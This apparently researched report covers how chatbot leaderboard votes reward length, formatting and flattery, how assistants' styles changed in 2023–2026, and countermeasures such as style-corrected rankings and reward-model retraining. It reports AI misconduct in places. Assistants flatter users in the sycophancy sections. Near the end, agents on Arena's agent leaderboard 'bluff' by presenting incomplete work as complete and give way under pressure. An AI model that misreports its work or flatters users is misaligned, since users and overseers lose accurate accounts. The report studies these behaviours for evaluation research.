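Language is an unlikely explanation. Longer answers win in French, but they also win on Arena and Scale AI's leaderboard, where votes are mostly in English, as they are on HUMAINE.

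The kind of task doesn't explain much either. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% were requests for technical help. Scale AI's users also mainly ask everyday questions, and only 12.4% of their prompts involve coding, yet they clearly favoured longer answers.

Controlling for differences between models can greatly reduce the measured advantage of long answers, but it doesn't explain HUMAINE's result. On Arena, Liu found that word count was the strongest of 11 style features. Its coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in battles between models with similar win rates, so much of the advantage of long answers came from stronger models writing more. In HUMAINE, longer answers did slightly worse even before Prolific controlled for which model wrote them.

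The voters are a more likely cause. HUMAINE is the only one of the four that pays people and requires a longer conversation, so its participants have more reason to read each answer and more opportunity to get tired of padding. Some complained of "walls of text", though others chose a long-winded model because its content was richer. Conversation length is probably not enough by itself. On Compar:IA, the estimate for answer length fell only from 10.9% to 7.7% in longer conversations, and that drop could be due to chance. The effect of payment is hard to separate from the rest of HUMAINE's design because none of the other three collections paid its voters.

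The collections may also have measured different things. Compar:IA counted tokens, so one answer in almost every pair is longer. If length hardly mattered, about half of the winners would be the longer answer. But Prolific reports that only about 15% of winners were the wordier answer, which suggests that its scoring model rated most pairs as equally wordy. Those ratings may have reflected whether an answer was longer than it needed to be. People could easily dislike padding and still prefer a longer answer that covers more. This fits Prolific's finding that thorough answers win because they are complete, while wordy, empty ones lose.

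Differences in measurement and in the voters could both contribute to the disagreement. Counting the tokens in HUMAINE's answers would show how much of it remains once length is measured the same way. The models may matter too. On Compar:IA, extra length helped much less when answers were already long, and people used to thorough answers may no longer be impressed by more text.

### Do voters only skim?

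Surge AI published the harshest criticism of Arena, *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, on 1 December 2025. Surge claimed that Arena's voters skim two answers for two seconds and click on the one that looks better, so a model can win with length, bold headers and emoji even when its answer is wrong. In one of Surge's examples, voters chose an answer with the claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is nearly twice as large.

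Surge AI sells human feedback and evaluations to AI developers, so it competes with Arena for their business. In 2026 it launched two leaderboards. For one, it recruited professional writers from its own platform as judges. Doctors, lawyers and engineers graded the other, which Surge AI promoted as an alternative to Arena's "two-second" votes. These interests don't make the criticism wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at its evidence.

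Surge AI gave no measurements of how long people spend reading. Its main figure is that it disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes. Choosing between the two answers at random would produce about the same rate of disagreement, so the figure would make Arena's votes almost worthless as a guide to Surge AI's judgments. But Surge AI did not explain how it chose the votes or who judged them, and a sample with many doubtful votes could produce the same figure. Chiang and colleagues had also found good agreement between Arena's voters and experts.

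Some of the newer evidence fits the criticism that voters skim responses. On Compar:IA, bold text, which is easy to see at a glance, mattered most when people had sent only one message. In Liu's analysis of Arena battles between evenly matched models, style features predicted the winner better than the models' overall win rates did.

Other evidence suggests that people read more than Surge AI claims. Vocabulary variety, which voters can hardly judge without reading, had a stronger link with winning on Compar:IA than bold text did. All 11 of Liu's style features together explained only about 4% of the variation in Arena's results. LMArena argues that unpaid votes are high-quality because people vote out of interest in their own questions, but interested people may not check the answers. Timing how long voters spend on each answer would be better evidence than either company has offered.

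Surge AI also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's pursuit of a high Arena rank was a major cause of its sycophancy problem in 2025. The report quoted an internal memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". If accurate, the report links the flattery to a public leaderboard more directly than OpenAI's published explanations, which discussed feedback from ChatGPT's own users. But Surge AI's summary does not date the memo, so it does not show whether Altman set this goal before the April update.

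More careful reading might reduce the advantage of padding and bold text, but it would probably not remove the reward for flattery. HUMAINE's participants were paid, held conversations of several turns and typically spent about 15 minutes on the task, yet they still tended to prefer the more sycophantic answer.

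## 2023–2026: how assistants and voters changed

Prolific found no trend toward more flattering answers across the 51 models on HUMAINE, though each generation should have flattered more than the last if votes had steadily shaped how assistants write. Answers should also have become longer and more heavily formatted with each generation, but the evidence on this is harder to interpret because ChatGPT's style changed direction within a few months. Arena's voters also changed, and came to reject answers they would once have accepted.

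### How Feedback Forensics measures a trait

Findeis and colleagues used the Feedback Forensics toolkit to compare Meta's two versions of Maverick. As in that comparison, an AI judge (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) picks the answer in each pair that shows more of a trait, or declares a tie. Judging which of two answers is friendlier is easier than rating friendliness on a scale that means the same thing for every prompt.

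The toolkit then compares the judge's picks with another set of picks. To find out what voters favour, it uses the voters' own choices. To find out how a model writes, it uses a label that always picks that model's answer. The result is a score called strength:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures agreement beyond chance:

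κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the two sets of picks agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, which is one half because the answers appear in random order. Suppose the judge finds one answer more verbose in 80 of 100 battles, and voters chose that answer in 48 of the 80. Then pₒ is 0.6, κ is 0.2, relevance is 0.8 and strength is 0.16. Strength also equals agreements minus disagreements, divided by all the battles, or (48 − 32)/100. A trait that seldom comes up therefore scores close to zero, even if voters care about it strongly when it does.

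### What Arena's voters favoured in 2024

Findeis and colleagues applied this to 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from June to August 2024. These were the traits most strongly linked to winning and losing:

| Linked to winning | Strength | Linked to losing | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
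| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

Findeis and colleagues' scores for formatting and length are almost equal, whereas LMSYS's regression from the same summer gave length a coefficient about eight times that of lists. The two results are compatible because Findeis and colleagues scored each trait separately, so their score for structure partly reflects length. They also did not control for which model wrote each answer. They caution that the scores show correlation, not what voters meant to reward.

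The size of the preference also depends on who is judging. In the MultiPref dataset, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. The preference for verbose answers was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The preference for formatting followed the same order, from 0.22 among experts to 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. Because they all judged the same pairs, the prompts can't explain the difference. A developer who replaces expert raters with an AI judge to save money may therefore unintentionally train on a stronger preference for length.

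Raters in the PRISM collection, which concentrates on controversial subjects, similarly preferred verbose, confident and correct answers. But they also favoured more polite and less casual language, so a chatty tone that does well on Arena might do badly there.

### Three families of assistants

To follow models over time, Findeis and colleagues chose 500 English prompts from the same Arena data and gave them to successive versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They compared every answer with one from GPT-4o, so a score of zero means a model shows a trait about as much as GPT-4o does. Because the prompts and the comparison model stayed the same, a trend can't be the result of people asking harder questions.

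ChatGPT's scores for verbosity were:

| Version | Verbosity compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | +0.23 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 |

A score of −0.85 means that GPT-4o wrote the more verbose answer in at least 85 of every 100 pairs. Formatting moved in the same directions. With 500 prompts, sampling error on such a score is at most about 0.09 either way, so the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is far too large to be explained by it. As in the Maverick comparison, though, the score measures how consistently one model wrote more, not how much more.

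A steady push towards elaboration would make answers keep growing, or stop growing once voters had had enough, so it does not predict this reversal. OpenAI also made GPT-5.1 warmer, so warmth rose while length fell in the same release, even though Arena's voters had rewarded both. Any link between the two traits in training was too weak to stop OpenAI from changing them separately.

The reversal doesn't rule out an influence from Arena. Arena's default ranking had adjusted for length and formatting since May 2025, six months before GPT-5.1 came out, so a company that wanted a high published rank had less reason by then to make its models write at length. OpenAI also had to consider its own users' complaints and the cost of generating extra words.

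Claude and Gemini changed less than ChatGPT did. Some traits, such as how often the models raised ethical considerations, hardly differed across the three families. Others, such as the use of bold and italics, differed a good deal between companies and between versions from the same company. The three families became more similar in how much they complimented the user. This is hard to explain if each company gains by flattering users a little more than its rivals do, unless something else was limiting flattery.

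These series cover only about a year and have three or four points each. Claude's has three Sonnet models followed by Opus 4.7, which is from a larger and more expensive line, so the last change may reflect the switch of line as well as the passage of time. The judge is itself a Gemini model, and Findeis and colleagues found that this affected the scores somewhat but did not change the overall picture.

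### A shift across companies

A longer comparison found a change that most developers shared. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, started with essays on climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation that six models had written for a 2024 dataset. They gave the same prompts to six models in 2026 and collected 1,000 texts per subject from each. They also reran Mistral 7B, one of the 2024 models. Its new essays were close in style to its old ones, so small differences in how the two sets were made probably explain little of the change.

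Rudnicka and Juzek found that a model's generation predicted its style better than its developer did. They measured how often each model used 150 common words in its essays on health misinformation, then used principal component analysis to find the combination of word frequencies that varied most across the texts. That combination accounted for 37.6% of the variation, and the next for only 11.6%. Although the analysis did not use dates, the main combination separated all six models in the 2024 set from five of the six in the 2026 set.

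The exception was Mistral Nemo, which Mistral had released in mid-2024. When the models are sorted by release date instead of by dataset, all 12 fall on the expected side. If style had nothing to do with date, a perfect split between seven older and five newer models would occur about once in 400 tries. The real probability is higher, because models from the same company, or from companies that copy one another, are not independent.

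The older models wrote formally and relied on nouns, with words such as "information", "individuals" and "professionals". The newer ones wrote more direct arguments and used "because", "but", "not" and "truth" more often. Contractions such as "don't" and "can't" rose from an average of 97 per million words to 3,139. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for most of that increase, but the other five newer models still averaged 857.

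The newer models also wrote more. Dividing each model's total words on health misinformation by 1,000 texts gives these approximate lengths:

| | 2024 set | Words per essay | 2026 set | Words per essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 590 | GPT-5.4 Mini | 1,260 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku | 870 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 950 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | 430 | Mistral Nemo | 520 |
| Average of all six | | 560 | | 900 |

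GPT-5.4 Mini reached the length limit in about 16% of these essays and would otherwise have written even more. So responses from OpenAI's models became much longer in this comparison but much shorter in the one by Findeis and colleagues, possibly because Rudnicka and Juzek asked a small model for essays through a programming interface, while Findeis and colleagues tested the chat versions on the questions Arena's visitors ask. The trend in the length of AI answers could therefore go up or down depending on which of a company's products is measured.

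Opening with a safety disclaimer almost disappeared from OpenAI's models, falling to 0.2% of texts for GPT-5.4 Mini, but became more common in Anthropic's, reaching 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Arena's voters had mildly disliked answers that dwelt on their own limitations. If they disliked safety disclaimers too, only OpenAI's models changed in the direction voters preferred.

Rudnicka and Juzek removed formatting before the analysis, so their study doesn't cover headings or bold text. The finding about generations also comes from a single subject, and other kinds of writing may have changed differently.

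*Same Voice, Different Lab* assessed 144 personality traits in nine leading models. It also found that models from different companies had generally converged on the same structured, systematic and precise assistant-like character. They differed mainly in traits such as how playful or poetic they were.

A regular test of every major release would show trends more clearly than these separate studies. AA-PersonalityBench, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, could serve as that test. According to the firm's *AI Model Evaluations*, it covers how models communicate, not whether they are correct. It combines 30 judged traits into eight indexes and adds 21 measured characteristics of the writing. The test data are private, which makes it harder for developers to train for it. It will show trends best if the firm keeps the prompts and the judging unchanged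 as new models arrive.

Arena's records could extend the history of answer length back to 2023. The public log of its first 16 months gives the number of tokens in both answers for nearly 1.8 million battles. Average length by month would be misleading because both the prompts and the models changed. A better series would compare older and newer models that answered similar prompts in the same weeks. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* instead used the recorded lengths to check whether models that were supposed to stay the same had changed.

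### Voters became harder to satisfy

That check was part of a study of the voters. People often complain that an assistant has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed it, but people's standards may also have risen. To separate these explanations, the researchers used only what they called frozen models, which were either dated versions that a company had promised not to change or models whose weights anyone could download. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Arena's visitors cast 1,260,967 blind votes on pairs of frozen models.

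The study turns on the difference between choosing an answer and accepting one. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and let *r* be the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter presses "both are bad" when:

max(q_A, q_B) < r

If two answers are worth 6 and 5 and a voter's standard is 4, the first answer wins. If the standard rises to 7, the voter rejects both, though the first is still better. A rising standard should therefore produce more rejections without changing the order of the models.

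To measure the change, the researchers gave each pair of models its own baseline and estimated a common monthly trend:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline for the pair + β × months since May 2023

The baseline accounts for the quality of the two models, so β reflects only changes in the verdicts on the same pair. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average rejection rate of 17.1%. The rejection rate rose in each of 14 pairs that people had judged often in both years, and their overall rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

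The researchers tried to explain the rise in other ways:

| Possible cause | How they tested it | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Used only easy, single-message English prompts | 1.30 points |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Used only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 points |
| Changes to Arena's website | Compared votes only between one change and the next | 1.03 points |
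| Different voters | Followed the same voters for at least a month | 1.90 points |

The rise held in every test, although it was smaller in some. New voters also arrived with higher standards. People whose first recorded vote came a month later were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject the same pair. Seeing a strong model in the previous battle did not make people harsher, so the change seems to come from long experience with better AI rather than from the last answer they read.

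The ranking held in 2024, because when voters picked a winner between two frozen models, their chance of picking the stronger one showed no trend. The extra rejections replaced wins for one model or the other, while ties stayed level.

A typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles at the end of that period, compared with 19.4% at the start. The figures can't show whether people demanded better answers or became better at noticing flaws. They also end in August 2024, and voters were identified by network address, which several people may share.

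A stable ranking does not prove that voters' taste in style stayed the same. The researchers tracked the stronger model in each pair, not the wordier one, and an average over many pairs can hide changes that cancel out. Researchers could use the log to test this more directly by taking pairs of frozen models in which one regularly writes longer answers and checking whether that model's share of wins changes from month to month. The style regressions suggest that voters' taste was fairly steady, since the coefficient for length was 0.249 in LMSYS's August 2024 analysis and 0.238 in the one from April 2025.

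Rising standards may matter more for the feedback companies collect themselves than for Arena's ranking. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, much like a vote of "both are bad". If ChatGPT's users became pickier in the same way, a model that never changed would get more thumbs-down each month. Its developer could wrongly conclude that people had tired of the model's style and change it unnecessarily.

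### Frozen models as a reference

Because nearly all the models shared the drift, the researchers could remove most of it. Eighteen frozen models had enough votes for the test, and 17 appeared to be getting worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in rejections from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted this from the model's own monthly change. This reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Rejections still clearly trended upward for three models and downward for one, so the correction works well on average but not for every model.

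Suppose visitors reject a model's battles 15% of the time in January and 21% in June, while rejections of the reference pairs rise from 17% to 22%. Five points of the model's six-percentage-point increase then reflect the voters, and only one is a reason to suspect the model.

The researchers propose that leaderboards keep a set of frozen models in circulation for this purpose and publish adjusted and unadjusted figures together. The unadjusted figure still matters because people's needs may really have grown. The researchers also suggest asking voters separately, each time, which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable.

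Saved answers would make a stricter reference than frozen models, which still have to answer new prompts. To measure preferences about style, a leaderboard could save pairs of answers with the same content, one plain and one full of headings, and show them to new voters every few months. Since the answers would stay the same, any change in the share of voters choosing headings would come from the voters. This would also test Wei and colleagues' idea that people come to like whatever style they see most.

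### What could explain the changes

No single cause fits both the gradual shift across companies and the sudden one in ChatGPT. Rudnicka and Juzek think that shared training data may have caused the gradual one. If several developers buy text from the same suppliers, a change in that text could alter all their models at once. This would explain why even words such as "because" and "and" became more or less common, since voters are unlikely to choose an answer for its conjunctions. But those words could also be correlated traits that changed along with something voters do notice, such as a more direct tone.

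OLMo 3, one of the newer models, provides a little evidence against leaderboards as the main cause. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, is a nonprofit with less to gain commercially from a high rank, yet the model's prose changed in the same direction as that of the big companies' models. The institute also uses preference tuning, however, so this evidence bears more on leaderboards than on training on approval in general.

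Deliberate design explains ChatGPT's reversal better than a change in shared data does. GPT-5.1 appeared only three months after GPT-5, and a change in shared data should have affected Claude and Gemini as well. OpenAI announced a new personality for GPT-5.1 and later described further changes to tone and length in its release notes. Meta had also given its two versions of Maverick very different styles, so a company can evidently change how a model writes when it wants to.

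Design and selection are hard to separate, because designers listen to users. OpenAI said that complaints about the loss of GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1. But a designer can act on one complaint or reverse a choice within weeks, while selection through votes favors whatever wins on average. ChatGPT's answers became shorter and less formatted with GPT-5.1, even though length and formatting had been the two traits most strongly linked to winning on Arena in 2024. This suggests that a company could override any pressure from those votes.

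Assistants could have converged on a similar level of compliments because companies copied whichever rival had found a tolerable one. Companies could also have been reacting to the flattery scandal of April 2025, which gave every developer a reason to test for the same fault. If they were copying, one company should have changed first and others followed, whereas a shared reaction should appear in each company's next release. Three or four versions per model family are too few to distinguish between these patterns.

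Chance remains a serious possibility, through decisions at individual companies rather than measurement error. A handful of companies decide how most assistants write, and one product manager's taste for short paragraphs can change the answers that hundreds of millions of people read. The goblin habit came from a decision about a single optional personality. If that decision had made answers slightly longer instead, the change might easily have looked like a response to voters' preferences.

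## Countermeasures and how well they work

A company can change an assistant's style in a single release, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5.1 write less than GPT-5. Keeping votes and user feedback from bringing the old habits back is harder. Leaderboard operators can adjust rankings or tighten testing rules, and developers can correct the rewards they train on. Both can also measure something other than which answer people like.

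### Correcting the ranking for style

Since May 2025, Arena's default text ranking has excluded the estimated effect of length and formatting, so length alone should now do little to raise a model's published rank. The correction is easy to make because a computer can count tokens and headings, and Arena can apply it to old votes as well as new ones. There is little evidence that it has changed how developers tune their models.

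Correcting for length alone also leaves developers free to win votes in other ways. Suppose a company has time for one change before a release, and each possible change would add an invented number of rating points:

| Change | Gain in the raw ranking | Gain after correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 40 | 0 |
| Warmer tone | 20 | 20 |
| Fewer mistakes | 15 | 15 |

In the raw ranking, the company gains most by making answers longer. Once the leaderboard corrects for length, it gains most by making them warmer, and fixing mistakes still helps less. If the leaderboard also corrected for warmth, improving accuracy would help most until someone discovered the larger gain of 16 points from adding emoji.

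The real incentives are just as unequal. Chen and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation of extra length adds 41 points on Arena and one of very positive tone adds about 5, so the length correction addresses by far the larger effect. Flattery may add more than tone does. Prolific's within-model odds ratio of 1.12 for sycophancy would convert to about 20 points on Arena's scale if Arena's voters had the same tastes as Prolific's participants.

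Style control could account for more features. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the LMSYS post by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang that introduced the method, suggests counting words associated with refusals or having a model extract features automatically. It also acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Flattery is especially difficult to add, because measuring it would require determining whether the praise was deserved.

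A single corrected rank can also hide what the correction did. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) gives each model's rank after each adjustment separately:

| Model | No correction | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

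Plain text had lowered o3's rank by four places, but the first and last columns don't show this because the other two corrections cancelled the gain from correcting for style. The Claude model fell to seventh when Scale AI adjusted for loading time, because it takes longer to answer and users tended to favour slower answers. But thinking also helped on harder prompts, so this correction may remove some of the benefit of better answers.

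Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and corrected rankings together, which at least makes these choices visible. But companies can then advertise whichever rank is higher, and three optional corrections already produce eight possible rankings.

### Rating accuracy as well as appeal

Arena's July 2026 factuality ranking checks answers directly for errors. Arena argues that rewarding style is fine in itself, since a chatbot has to communicate well, but that a stylish answer can hide errors.

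Arena takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims that someone could check on the web. AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average wins the comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then looks for the ratings that best fit both the votes and these factual comparisons, by minimising:

total error = (1 − w) × error on votes + w × error on factual comparisons

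The weight *w* is 0.25 by default. The full formula also has a small penalty that keeps ratings from becoming extreme. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, so a model never loses by avoiding such claims. Votes are supposed to discourage models from avoiding them all the time.

By launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims. Over 1.3 million came from ordinary text battles, and 87% of those were true. Factuality and popularity were only weakly related. Vote-based ratings had risen over time for nearly every company, but only OpenAI's main models had also become steadily more factual. This fits the idea that voters reward something besides accuracy, which could as easily be clearer explanations or better code as flattery.

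Because the score is an average, an answer with one safe claim rated 99% likely to be true beats an answer with ten claims averaging 95%, even if the second is far more useful. This discourages padding an answer with doubtful details, but it also makes thorough answers riskier. The score mostly misses flattery because Arena leaves out opinions. If a model calls a bad business plan brilliant, for example, it has made no claim that a search agent can check.

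The ranking probably has little influence on developers so far. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, visitors have to open a filter menu to see it, while the corrected vote ranking appears by default.

### Rules for testing variants

If a developer wants a public score before a model's general release, Arena requires it to announce publicly that the model is coming, release that same model and keep it available for at least 30 days. Since 18 September 2025, according to Arena's changelog, scores from anonymous tests have also carried the "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. These rules still allow a developer to test 27 variants privately and release the one voters like best.

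*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested limiting companies to testing three variants at a time, which would reduce the effect of choosing the highest-rated variant. If the spread among variants is the same, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. If formatting has a correlation of 0.5 with the measured rating, the chosen model will be about 0.4 standard deviations more formatted than the average variant, instead of 1.0. But a company could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three. It can also use its own reward model to screen hundreds of versions before it submits any.

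A limit could also cost Arena revenue, because it sells evaluations to the same developers.

Disclosure would help outsiders more than a limit would. If companies published every variant's score, outsiders could estimate how much luck had raised the winning score. To find out whether voters had selected for style, they would also need sample answers, which would show whether the highest-scoring variant was also the wordiest or the most flattering. Companies are likely to object that this would reveal unreleased work, but they could publish the answers after releasing the chosen model.

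Scale AI is stricter than Arena about sharing data. It promises not to give outsiders the votes behind its ranking, or similar data collected in the previous 60 days. The delay makes it harder to train on the latest prompts, but does little to stop developers from tuning style to voters' preferences. Voters' preference for longer answers has been fairly steady, so a developer could learn it from data many months old.

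### Training reward models to ignore style

Changes to a public ranking don't affect a developer that trains on its own users' feedback. That developer has to correct its reward model instead. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to do this for five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

The researchers first measured how much reward models favour each feature when the content stays the same. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by adding wordy phrases or turning a sentence into a list, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because rewriting also changes other things about a text. Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, lists and jargon came from Arena, while the sycophancy questions were written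 to include an opinion, such as a suggestion that modern art is lazy. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

The four reward models were trained on a widely used data collection called Skywork. Across all five features, their rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%, because the models often ranked an impressive or general answer higher when people preferred the other one.

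People and reward models agreed most closely on lists. The reward models favored the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people favored it about as often. This is one of the few direct tests of formatting with the content held nearly constant, and it suggests that people prefer lists, at least for short questions. A reward model that scores lists highly is therefore predicting people's choices correctly, so developers who want plainer answers will not get them by training it to match people more closely.

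The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. This is evidence against Prolific's argument that reward models will overvalue flattery, though only for obvious flattery, such as congratulating the user on an "insightful question" about exercise. The general-purpose models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse as judges, choosing the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the raters did not have.

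To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature. GPT-4o then added the feature to the answer that people had rejected. In the new pair, the plain answer still wins and the flattering or wordy one loses, so the reward model learns that the feature does not make an answer better. They mixed in ordinary examples from Arena and trained the reward models further on the combined data. Disagreement with people changed as follows:

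| Feature | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Lists | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |
| Average | −6.9 points (39.4% to 32.5%) |

The average gap between how often reward models chose the exaggerated version and how often people did also fell, from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed, so the correction did not appear to reduce general quality.

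The improvements for vagueness and jargon are large, but with only 100 pairs per feature, the three smaller changes could easily be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not already favoured lists or flattery more than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely, since the added feature always appears in the losing answer and nothing in the new pairs limits how strongly the model learns to penalise it. Cheng and colleagues' training against emotional validation also overshot the human rate.

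Matching human preferences is also a questionable goal where flattery is concerned. If a user enjoys hearing that a bad argument is good, a perfectly calibrated reward model will reward the assistant for saying so. A developer who wants less flattery than people choose has to decide how much is right and accept that some users will rate the assistant lower. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used only single questions in English, although sycophancy may build up over a conversation. They tested the reward models rather than an assistant trained with them.

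According to summaries on Arena's blog, its researchers trained image generators in 2026 on 5 million votes together with explicit criteria, and one of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's text-to-image ranking. In November they reported training a model to build applications using only a reward from AI agents that used the finished applications, and the model gained 50 Arena points. So a model can become more popular with voters without training on their votes, at least when its product either works or doesn't, unlike advice and essays.

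### Tests and rules before release

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process after the April 2025 update. Such tests can catch a sudden change but miss a gradual one. If a company blocks any release that is more than two percentage points more sycophantic than the last, five releases in a row could each pass and still leave the assistant ten points more sycophantic. Comparing every candidate with one fixed older version, much as a leaderboard could use frozen models, would show the total change.

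If the user is wrong in every test case, a model that disagrees with everyone gets a perfect score. A good test therefore also needs users who are right, or disputes retold from both sides like those Cheng and colleagues used. It should include long conversations and stored memories, since Jain and Park found that real context often made models more agreeable. People should also check the grading, because Arena found in September 2026 that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than humans did. A company that has its model grade its own tone may therefore approve of that tone too readily.

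When a company publishes rules for its assistant, outsiders can compare the assistant's behaviour with them. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent, and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. It reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. The change makes compliance harder to check. A limit on bullet points can be tested by counting them, but two reasonable people may disagree about whether a kind answer to a poor poem was honest. However, a model that follows every formatting rule can still flatter users.

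### Letting users set the style

If people disagree about length and warmth, an assistant could let each of them choose. ChatGPT already has presets and controls for warmth, conciseness and emoji. This weakens the link between votes and style, because a developer no longer has to find one style that pleases the average voter. But most people probably keep the default, and a habit trained into one preset can spread to the others, as the Nerdy personality's habit of mentioning goblins did.

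Training for individual tastes also requires a reward model that can predict what a particular user prefers. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 288 imaginary users. Each has one of 18 sets of values, taken from answers to the World Values Survey, and one of 16 combinations of style preferences covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Six reward models and AI judges received a description of a user and picked which of two answers that user would prefer.

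Without a description of the user, the models tended to favour long and confident answers. With a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best model chose correctly about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when it saw just the relevant statements. Still, the models had trouble picking out the relevant statements from a long profile. When a user's values pointed to one answer and their preferred style to the other, the models tended to choose the one in the preferred style.

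These were 2025 models judging artificial conversations, and newer models may do better. The results still favour a few direct controls, such as "short" or "plain", over asking a model to infer a style from everything it knows about someone.

Style controls should not let users choose how much an assistant agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement, not tone, made people feel more in the right, so an assistant could offer a warm or a cool manner and give the same verdict in both. Training a model to be warm could also make it agree more, so developers would need to test every preset with the same bad idea to check that the verdict stays the same.

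### Expert voters and later judgments

Recruiting more careful voters, such as experts, might not change much, since experts in the MultiPref data liked wordy answers only slightly less than other people did. Experts also cost more and are harder to find in every field. Arena's Expert ranking, which opened in November 2025, uses the 5.5% of prompts that Arena considers most specialised and demanding, but it does not recruit expert voters. Anyone may have written these prompts, and the person who wrote each one still chooses the winner. Harder prompts may make substance matter more, though someone asking a difficult legal question may be the least able to spot a wrong answer.

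Leaderboard operators could also ask people to judge an answer again a week later, after they had followed the recipe or sent the letter. Arena, Compar:IA and HUMAINE all collect their votes during or just after the conversation. Later votes would penalise confident mistakes that people had since discovered, and perhaps padding that they enjoyed only at first. Collecting them would take longer, and the people who replied might not be typical users. The method might also fail to penalise flattery in personal matters, because someone who was told they were right in a quarrel, and never apologised, may still think a week later that the advice was excellent.

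### Measuring whether the work got done

Arena's agent leaderboard comes closest to measuring results. It covers tasks in which a model uses tools to write code, research a question or produce a document. When Arena launched the leaderboard in June 2026, it reported that in one week people gave agents 160,480 tasks and downloaded more than 50,000 files.

Arena assigns the model in each session at random. The effect of a model is then the difference between two averages:

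effect of model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across all models

If 70% of tasks succeed with one model and 62% succeed on average, its effect is +8 points. Because users don't choose the model, the gap can't come from one model attracting easier tasks. Arena originally calculated such effects for five signals and averaged them:

| Signal | What counted as good | Who or what decided |
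|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user approved the result | User |
| Praise or complaint | More praise than complaints | User |
| Steerability | The user accepted a correction | User |
| Bash recovery | Few attempts to recover from a failed command | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | No calls to tools that don't exist | Computer |

Three of the five still depended on keeping the user happy. Pleasing a user is harder with a broken program than with an essay, but an agent can also win approval by presenting incomplete work as complete. Arena observed some agents doing this and called it "bluffing". It also found that agents that pushed back against a user usually sounded firm but gave way under pressure. Sycophancy can therefore affect an agent leaderboard too.

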